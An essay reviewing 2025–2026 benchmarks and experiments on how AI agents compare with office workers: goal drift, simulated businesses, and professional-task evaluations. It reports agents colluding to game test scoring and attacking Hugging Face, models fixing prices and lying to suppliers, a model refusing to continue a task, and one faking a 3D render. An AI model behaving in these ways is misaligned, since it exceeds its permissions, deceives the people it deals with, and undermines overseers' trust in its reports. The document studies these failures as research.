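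Of all runs, 15.7% broke at least one safety requirement, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. Astra did so in 9.4% of its runs. Of the runs that met every correctness requirement, 9.9% still broke a safety requirement. But "safety" is defined broadly here. The safety requirement that systems broke most often in the public tasks was to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup counted as breaking it. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, judged most tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions on safety requirements, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, so the 15.7% figure may be too high.

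No people did the ShellBench tasks, so it is unclear how often a careful person would break the same requirements. But some failures would worry an employer. In a task about freight charges, 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

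## Do they keep to a goal?

A system that can work in an office's software for hours also has to keep working towards what its employer asked for. This is called goal persistence, and it can fail in four ways. Suppose a manager wants someone to get £4,000 from a builder who ignores letters, without threatening to take him to court. Whoever gets the job may stop too early, after two letters. They may drift to another goal, offering the builder easier and easier terms until keeping him happy matters more than getting the money. They may forget the constraint and threaten him with court. Or they may overreach and get the money by means the manager never authorized, such as forging a solicitor's letter.

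Employees also give up on dull or hopeless work, though they usually know they have. In an early evaluation of GPT-4o, METR listed abruptly giving up among the model's typical failures. Employees forget instructions too, but they seldom forget several at once, as a system can when its scaffold summarizes a full context window. Employees can also overreach. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, because the bank had set sales targets they couldn't meet honestly.

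### A fund manager under pressure

Drift is hard to notice because each step can look reasonable. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step covered one quarter, in which the model read the latest prices and bought or sold shares. The shares fell into two groups, so no purchase could serve both goals.

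In one setting, the system received messages over 30 quarters that favoured the other goal. News articles described how well competitors were doing, and investors and staff wrote to complain. Once the system began to drift, articles praised its new direction. No message told it to change its goal. The researchers compared its purchases with those of the same model left in peace:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

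φ_b is the fraction of the available money that went into the right group of stocks without pressure, and φ_e is the fraction with pressure. If φ_b is 80% and φ_e is 60%, the drift is 0.2. Each run was repeated with 20 random variations.

Every model drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal, with drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for systems told to make profits and 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions called this the "one and only goal". The high scores probably make the models look worse than they are. A human manager who kept getting letters from her own investors might well conclude that they wanted something different, although she would ask before moving the money. Messages were most persuasive when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by explaining how a policy change would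 help pension funds.

In a harder setting, the system had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch by itself to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the models drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right shares after the switch, even when the first phase had filled over 90,000 tokens. The more common failure was to buy the right new shares but keep the high-emission ones. Office workers do much the same when they apply a new policy to new customers but leave the old arrangements in place.

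Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models mostly drifted little, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the system's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern in the record, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Similarly, wrong answers in a running total led models to give more wrong answers.

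Later models do better at the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a firmer version of the instructions and scored the portfolio at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in shares that fit the assigned goal, M is the money in the other group and T is the total budget. A portfolio split 70 to 30 in favour of the assigned goal scores 0.3. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

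But the result changed when these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason before answering continued in the wrong direction. Claude and Gemini with reasoning usually identified the right goal but still had trouble returning to it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the takeover followed a long phase of pursuing the temporary goal. A new clerk may also copy her predecessor's mistakes for a while, especially if nobody mentions them. For an employer, the practical risk is that a good model will continue a bad one's mistakes when it takes over the work.

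Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The pressure came from the administration's messages and from patient deaths, since critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the recent models kept to the goal. This counts as success on the drift score, which doesn't distinguish a lapse from a justified objection. But many nurses would refuse the assignment, and a hospital would have good reason to want them to.

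### The business that was dead

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a system keeps to a goal when nobody argues against it. The system runs a small simulated business, starting with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings, while a second program does the physical work, such as filling the machine. The main system sees the last 30,000 tokens of the record and can store notes. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of the system's cash and stock at the end. Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the test beforehand, also did it for five hours.

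| | Average final value | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The human baseline is weak because it comes from one person, whose five hours covered only 67 simulated days. The longest o3-mini run reached 222 days, so some systems had much more time to earn. The worst runs are more informative than this comparison. In its best runs, Claude tracked sales and found that weekends were busier, which the person had missed, but in one run it sold nothing.

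The collapses usually began with a small mistake. For example, the system ordered the machine filled on the morning of the delivery date given in an email, although the goods were due later that day. The second program reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In Claude's shortest run, the system concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure and then found that the $2 fee was still leaving the account. It reported this to the FBI as a crime. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and kept refusing. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent him increasingly extreme legal threats, eventually giving him one second to pay. In its worst run, o3-mini described its tool calls in prose instead of making them for about 1,300 messages.

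Full memory doesn't explain these failures. On average, Claude's sales stopped 51 days after its 30,000-token memory had filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Claude stopped because it believed its goal had become impossible, not because it had adopted a different one. Cohen and Levesque consider such a belief a legitimate reason to drop a commitment. But Claude's belief was false, and it didn't do the simple check that would have corrected it.

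### Better shopkeepers, worse manners

Newer models rarely seem to go wrong in this way. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The gap between the two figures is only a rough guide, because the human figure was calculated rather than achieved in play, and Opus 5 was competing with other systems.

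In making the money, Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In the same competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize the balance, so the systems broke no explicit rule. A shopkeeper with the same instructions would normally assume they didn't permit fraud.

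A model can behave better and still get worse results. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did, and saw no sign of the deception those models had used. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) doesn't show that honesty was the reason, since the model also did worse on another test, Blueprint-Bench 2. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the earlier models' behavior. It falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted less, and in other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

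*AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer tests that put systems in charge of online shops or a supermarket. It notes that the final result shows little about why a system succeeded or failed, so some of these tests also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Tungsten at a loss

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real goods. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in a post called *Project Vend*, were to make profits by stocking popular products and to keep its balance from falling below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office's chat program.

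Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual things, but it lost money, and employees talked it into selling them cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, far below cost. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concludes that the company would not hire it. The tungsten sales look like drift from making a profit towards pleasing customers, which fits Arike and colleagues' finding that appeals to helpfulness work best at causing such drift. A new shop assistant might also give a friendly customer a discount, but would probably stop after seeing what the shop had paid for the cubes.

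By December 2025 the shop had newer models, software for keeping customer records and more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with losses had largely disappeared. Both the models and the tools had changed, so the experiment can't show which caused the improvement. The experiment also had no comparable shop run by a person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that customers could still manipulate the system and that legal problems remained. Futurism reports that in a similar experiment at a newspaper's office, the system started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering, among other things, a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

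### Past the limits

The most serious recent failure involved systems that kept trying instead of giving up. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing systems that were supposed to work separately on computer-security tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the systems contacted each other and looked for ways to get a passing score without solving the tasks. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

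The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the systems were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR's later inquiry found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Of 100 systems that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave this as a reason in their written reasoning and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other systems' records; a system could have several reasons. METR used language models to sort the reasons and had no time to check the results in detail, so the exact counts may be wrong.

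These systems remembered the limits, so better memory wouldn't have helped. In the records that METR sampled, they often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One refused to take part and another held back from the most damaging actions, but such doubts rarely changed what a system did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the systems rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried to trick the scoring software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

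Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and according to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more across the major AI companies. People also cheat to meet targets, as staff at Wells Fargo did. But an employee who broke into another company could go to prison, and most would rather report that the task can't be done.

### Whose goal was it?

Persistence of this kind is evidence for agency on Dennett's account. The systems tried many routes to a passing score, and someone who knew they were trying to pass could predict their behavior better than someone who knew only the steps so far. Arike and colleagues take the same approach to their fund manager and make no claim about what goes on inside it. The July incident fits Bratman's account of intention less well, because these systems wrote down a serious reason to drop their plan and then mostly carried on.

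None of this shows that the systems had goals of their own, because the pursuit began with a test that OpenAI had given them. The best candidate for such a goal is helping each other. Some put their own tasks at risk, or ended them early, to gather information for the rest, although they hadn't been instructed to. But there are less dramatic explanations. Several believed that their own task was already lost, so they had little to lose by helping. Others had received repeated appeals for help, and models can pick up a goal from the text around them, as the ones that inherited GPT-4o mini's fund did.

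To find a goal of the system's own, an experimenter has to vary the assigned goal and see what stays the same. Menon and colleagues came close to this. They told models to pursue profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits. Either a preference for profit or inertia could explain this, since profit was their first goal. To distinguish the two, the experiment would also have to start models on emissions and then switch them to profit. Inertia would keep them on emissions, while a preference for profit would lead them to switch. The messages opposing each goal would also have to mirror each other. In the original experiment, Arike and colleagues found that models drifted further from profit than from emissions, but couldn't tell whether the models' preferences or differences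 in the messages were responsible.

Suppose the wholesaler suspects that the invoice system has its own goal of marking accounts "settled" whether or not the money has arrived, perhaps because training rewarded it for tasks that looked finished. An experimenter could tell the system to settle accounts in some runs, to reopen accounts closed by mistake in others, and to do a neutral job, such as summarizing the ledger, in the rest. Every run would start with an empty record, and no message would favour either side. If the system marks accounts as settled only when told to, the goal is the employer's. If it also does so during the neutral job, it has at least a tendency to settle accounts. The strongest evidence of a goal would be that the system keeps settling accounts when told to reopen them, and finds another way to do it when the experimenter disables the usual one. This should happen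 across different wordings and different software, since otherwise the system may only have misread one instruction.

Repeating the experiment on versions of the model saved at different stages of training could show where the goal came from. METR has similarly asked AI companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. A positive result still wouldn't satisfy Barandiaran and his colleagues, who would ask what the system stands to lose if the accounts stay open.

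## How does their finished work compare with a professional's?

Two tests judge language-model systems by comparing their finished work with a professional's, regardless of how they produced it. OpenAI's GDPval uses assignments from 44 occupations, typically to produce a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI run the Remote Labor Index, which mostly uses projects that freelancers had already done for clients, such as animations and building plans. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

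### Two reports without names

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished version. The paper reports an average of seven hours of work per task, but a few very long tasks raise that average, and half of the tasks take four hours or less.

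People have graded only 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. Each grader works in the task's occupation, reads the request and the files, and ranks the pieces of work without being told who or what made them. One comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The blinding wasn't perfect, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

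In September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work rated better than the professional's or equal to it. That sounds like a near tie, but the level that would count as equal is a little above 50%. If graders call a share t of comparisons a draw, two equally good professionals will each win or draw

(1 + t) / 2

of the time, which is 55% if one comparison in ten is a draw. Scores have passed that level since. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro won or drew 74.1% of its comparisons. Anyone comparing later scores needs to know which one is meant, because the public leaderboard has a rate for wins alone and another for wins and draws together, as Epoch AI notes.

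Experts often disagree about which piece is better. Two human graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts re-rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% called it bad or worse, including roughly 3% who called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. So work that loses on GDPval is often still usable by an employer, and the score partly reflects the graders' taste.

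Preferences depended partly on file format. Claude did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Claude's slides and documents looked better, while GPT-5 was stronger at following instructions and getting calculations right, so an employer who cares more about the figures than the layout might prefer GPT-5. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to turn each page into an image and check it before submitting, the squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5 could already inspect its own pages but had done so only 15% of the time. With the new prompt, that rose to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

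The requests also include more detail than a manager usually gives, such as where in the files to find the data and how to format the result. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing such detail, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Epoch AI describes GDPval as covering "well-specified tasks". It also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data or talking to other people, which makes up much of the accounts clerk's job. The best models came close to parity with professionals in wholesale trade, her sector, but that result rests on about 25 tasks, which may not resemble hers.

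### What a win rate is worth

Patwardhan and colleagues used the win rate to estimate how much time a system would save if an expert checked its work and redid whatever wasn't good enough. The expected time per task is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time to review the result, w is the win rate and H is how long the expert takes to do the task alone. On the graded tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so

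T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

or about 11% less than doing the task without it. Taken alone, GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the expert. Nearly all of that advantage went on reading its work and replacing the parts that failed. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, and using it this way would have made the expert slower.

On these numbers, a system has to win about 28% of the time before it saves any time. At a 74% win rate, it would nearly halve the expert's time. The formula assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad, which is optimistic when experts disagree in almost three cases out of ten. It also leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that nobody catches, as the researchers acknowledge. On the other hand, it ignores the time most offices spend checking human work, and it assumes the expert starts from scratch whenever the system loses, though many of the losing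 pieces only needed improving.

### Would a client pay for it?

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and more varied. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, hired 358 freelancers through the website Upwork, most of whom sold them samples of past work. After sorting through 550 projects and adding others from elsewhere, they kept 240. Each includes a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The average project had taken a person 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

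Graders compare the system's deliverable with the freelancer's and judge it too poor for a reasonable client to accept, as good as the freelancer's, or better. They can't penalize the system for a small flaw or omission if the freelancer's version has a similar one. Three people grade each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects where the system's work is judged as good as the freelancer's or better. The researchers first tried scoring against a checklist, but gave it up because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

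In GDPval, experts choose which of two pieces they prefer, so an acceptable piece can lose. Here, a piece passes if it is at least as good as the work the client accepted. That standard should be easier to meet, but GPT-5 met it on only 1.7% of projects. The difference must come mainly from the projects, which call for video, sound and three-dimensional models far more often than for reports.

The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly everything fails. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. In 2025 the verdicts were mostly easy because the faults were obvious. Graders took 11 minutes on average, and the researchers checked every pass themselves. Mazeika and colleagues expect both the time needed and the disagreement to grow as the work improves. A grader with a 20-minute limit may then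 miss a fault that a client would find in a week of using the files, which would make the newer scores too high.

The selection of projects biases the results in both directions. The researchers left out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, which would probably be hard for AI systems. They also left out most kinds of commercial writing, because AI could already do many of those jobs. Bookkeeping isn't among the 23 categories in the final set. An automation rate is therefore a share of these 240 projects, not of all remote work.

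### A flat to redesign

One of the published briefs is for a new bathroom and furniture plans for a flat. The client supplies an official floor plan in metric units, photographs of the bathroom and a sheet of extra measurements. The designer has to propose three versions of the bathroom, with the toilet in a marked position, and six ways of furnishing the flat. She also has to draw the lighting, sockets, floor finishes and toilet installation for the furniture plan she likes best.

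This comes to about thirty files. Each bathroom needs at least three renders, which are realistic pictures made from a 3D computer model, and the client wants the model too. The furniture plans must be in feet and inches. Another file must trace the old floor plan to scale, with the walls, doors and windows in the right places. The files must agree, because the builder can't use them if a window is in one place in the picture and another in the plan.

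In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's report *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared three newer systems on what appears to be the same project. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was a misshapen block with no surface materials. A client could have approved the picture and chosen tiles from it before finding out that the room hadn't been designed. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, and Claude Fable 5 had the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed model. Even so, the Center for AI Safety judged that a client wouldn't accept Fable 5's version as finished work.

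The fake picture resembles the invented bill amounts in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford comparison, where a system also produced the visible part of the result without doing the work behind it. The picture in this project was supposed to show what the model looked like. Using an image generator is fine for an advertisement, where the client only wants a picture.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Reported | System | Automation rate | Budget per project |
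|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | up to $30 |
| | Manus | 2.5% | up to $30 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | not given |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | not given |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | not given |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | not given |

The July scores also appear on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The November scores come second-hand from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site that cites the leaderboard of 10 November. Small differences in the table mean little. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by five projects out of 240, and Opus 5.5 beat Astra by about one.

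The first systems did even worse by dollar value than by completion rate. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. But it completed only six, so one expensive success would have raised the figure a lot.

The 2025 and 2026 systems worked under very different conditions. In 2025 a deliverable cost $2.34 to generate on average, and Scale AI's setup for working with a mouse and screen gave each project an hour by default. By July 2026 a system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a critic and, when a project needed it, a powerful graphics processor.

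The critic is a second system that reviews the work as a demanding client would. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the results with the brief. The first system then revises the work, and this repeats until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because systems tend to overrate their own work. The critic's feedback also prompts further work that can use a larger budget. More money alone would probably have changed little in the 2025 runs, because the systems stopped when they judged the work finished, and none reached the $30 limit.

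The Center for AI Safety gives no figures for the same model with and without the critic, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models. Two comparisons help a little. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects through a command line and 0.8% with a mouse and screen, a difference of only two projects. In July, Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold, both with a critic. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but mainly because its tokens cost more, so most of that gap is probably due to the model.

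The time limit was still 24 hours in November, according to Welingelichte Kringen, so a longer limit can't explain the jump to 41.3%. More surprisingly, Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1 on the same leaderboard. A larger budget or a stricter critic could have contributed to that increase, so it would be rash to credit the model with all of it until the conditions are published side by side.

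The Center for AI Safety has described the score as doubling every three months. This fits the results so far, since four doublings of 2.5% make 40% and the rise took a little over a year. But the score can double only once more, because it cannot exceed 100%. The scores also don't show whether the remaining projects are slightly or far beyond what current systems can do.

### A judge that can't open the file

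Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built a language-model system to do it. This automated judge opened the AI's work and the professional's in the proper programs, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its pass rate for four earlier AI systems was about the same as the human graders' rate of 3.3%, then had it grade two newer models.

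The automated grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human graders passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The automated grader had matched people on the older models, but it overrated these newer ones by a factor of two to three. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

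GPT-5.5's bathroom shows how this can happen. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D model in a design program, turn it around and compare it with the picture. The judge is itself a language-model system, and operating such programs is among the things these systems do worst. Older language models often delivered visibly broken or incomplete files that a quick look was enough to reject, but newer ones deliver work that looks finished and has faults that only show up when somebody uses it.

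GDPval also has an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves. That doesn't show that it can reliably measure progress. The automated judge for the freelance projects also matched people well on the models it was adjusted to, but its errors all went in the same direction once the work improved. The Center for AI Safety and OpenAI both still treat human grading as the standard.

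The critic presumably has the same weakness, since it inspects files in much the same way. It can send back a video that stops after eight seconds, but it might well approve a fake render. If so, revising the work until the critic approves it could improve its chance of passing inspection more than its usefulness. The human graders' scores would reflect only what the graders could see.

### Long jobs and short ones

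Systems fail more often on METR's software tasks that take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long the freelancer had taken, the share that each model completed stayed level or rose slightly with length. The center therefore decided against calculating a time horizon.

In GDPval, win rates followed the usual pattern: they were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily after that. The freelance projects probably differ because they are less alike than GDPval's tasks. If most assignments end in a document or a spreadsheet, a longer one is mainly bigger, with more chances to go wrong. Among the freelance projects, length also varies with the kind of work. The systems still can't write down the notes of a recorded tune, which takes a trained musician little time, but they can finish in minutes an illustration or a program that may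 take a person many hours.

### Logos pass, houses fail

In the first round, in 2025, the systems' few successes were mostly in audio, graphic design, report writing, collecting data from the web and programming interactive charts. In audio, they made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and joined a voice-over to its opening and closing music. In graphic design, they made logos and advertisements, including two Halloween ads for a recipe company's sale.

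The failures were often crude. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' comments on roughly 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and contradictions between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these faults. One client who wanted eight minutes of video would have received eight seconds. A house looked different from one view to the next. Some web games worked but had graphics that no client would pay for.

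By July 2026 the faults were subtler. One project asked for an existing engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by an elongated one with pointed ends. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the small claws holding the stone were crudely rounded, and a jeweller would have noticed. In an animated advertisement for a tree-care firm, the newer systems' animation was smoother and better timed to the voice-over, though none of Fable 5's three published examples was good enough to accept. According to Welingelichte Kringen, projects whose many files have to fit together, such as building plans, remained among the hardest in November.

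These results fit Mazeika and colleagues' 2025 explanation that many failures come from systems being unable to check their own work. A system can run a program and read the error message, or count the rows in a table. It has much more trouble judging whether an animation looks natural or a game is fun, and it can't walk around a building. If so, a system's performance depends more on how easily it can see its mistakes than on how difficult people find the work. This would also explain why the critic helped so much, and why systems are much better at the reports and spreadsheets in GDPval.

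Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found a similar unevenness when he tested an early version of Fable 5.2 for his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked it for a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for twenty minutes' work a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects were about to receive funding. For the first issue, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick wrote that he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in at the end of a semester. He stopped before finding out whether the system could run the business.

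Fable 5.2 also wrote an academic paper about what happens when registering a company becomes cheaper. He thought the question was important and the research design clever, and he spent less than an hour on the paper himself. But it ran to 182 pages, because whenever a reviewing system raised an objection, Fable 5.2 added another analysis and never cut anything. Repeated criticism made the paper more thorough but harder to read. Fable 5.2 had also been told to register its plan publicly before starting, but it didn't, and it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results.

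These are one person's impressions, without a blind comparison, and no one has fully checked the paper. Still, they are consistent with a more formal test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), where none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. In another of Mollick's experiments, Fable 5.2 rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but very dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't identified any of them itself.

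## How do they fare when the assignment is incomplete?

A wholesaler's manager leaves the accounts clerk a note: "Restaurant account ready for Thursday, please." The clerk knows that the restaurant's owner is coming in that day to ask for better terms. She also knows that "ready" means a single page with the balance at the top, because the manager never reads a second page. The figures are spread over three account numbers and a folder of old emails. While adding them up, she notices that the restaurant is still getting a discount that expired in March. Nobody asked about the discount, but the manager will want to know about it before offering another one. If the clerk can't tell whether someone extended it, she walks down the corridor and asks.

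A self-contained brief would have spared her most of this work by including the right files, a description of the page and the discount. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the system everything it needs in the request and its attachments, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organization Epoch AI. The system can't ask questions or get comments on a draft, and it doesn't have to consider the company's policies or strategy. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that a system with top marks on such tests would change office jobs without taking them over. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

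Several tests from 2026 withhold some of this help.

### Two thousand files

*APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, built it with 256 experts, including former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers. The instructions are clear, but the system has to find what it needs in folders that also hold duplicates and half-finished projects. In one task that Brand and Burnham describe, the system must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The folders also contain another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU.

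Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. Even in February, 30% was a poor estimate of how much of a junior banker's work the model could do. The experts had used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much this had made the tasks differ from ordinary work. They also suspected that the scaffold limited the models' performance. Many of its 79 tools repackaged ordinary programs that the models could probably have used better directly.

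Human experts who hadn't seen the tasks before did 96 of the same ones from scratch, to check that they were possible and that the marking was fair. They took 1.37 hours on average, less than the 1.70 hours that experts had estimated. The check revealed small faults in 10% of the tasks.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, requires models to search much more material. Under30CEO, a business site, describes a finance task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the facts in roughly 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. The default time limit is eight hours. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12% of tasks, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law.

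Each of the eleven fields counts equally towards the GDPx score, so those zeros pull it down. If Opus 5.5 got nothing in finance and law, it must have averaged about 15% in the other nine. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. A refusal doesn't show that a model couldn't do the work. Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026), an automated French summary of an article in The Decoder, cites critics who object that each field has few tasks and that test conditions differed between models. A gap of one or two points between models therefore means little, but the gap between 12% and 60% is still clear.

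SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and AI infrastructure, got the tasks from fourteen outside partners. It chose fields where it expects AI to earn money soonest and left out others, such as insurance and government. Under30CEO gives no score for people.

Newer models are better at finding facts when they know exactly what to look for. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models use real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The clerk's note contained no such question, so she had to work out for herself that the discount was worth looking up.

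### The deadline Anna didn't ask about

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this kind of initiative in tax work. In one case, a client called Anna asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna moved out in August 2024, so a system that told her either date would meet this test would have answered her question correctly.

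But the five-year period moves forward with the date of sale. From about the end of August 2027, Anna would have lived there for less than two years of that period. If a buyer pulled out and delayed the sale past that date, she could lose the exclusion. Claude Opus mentioned this in all five attempts, and OpenAI's Astra in none.

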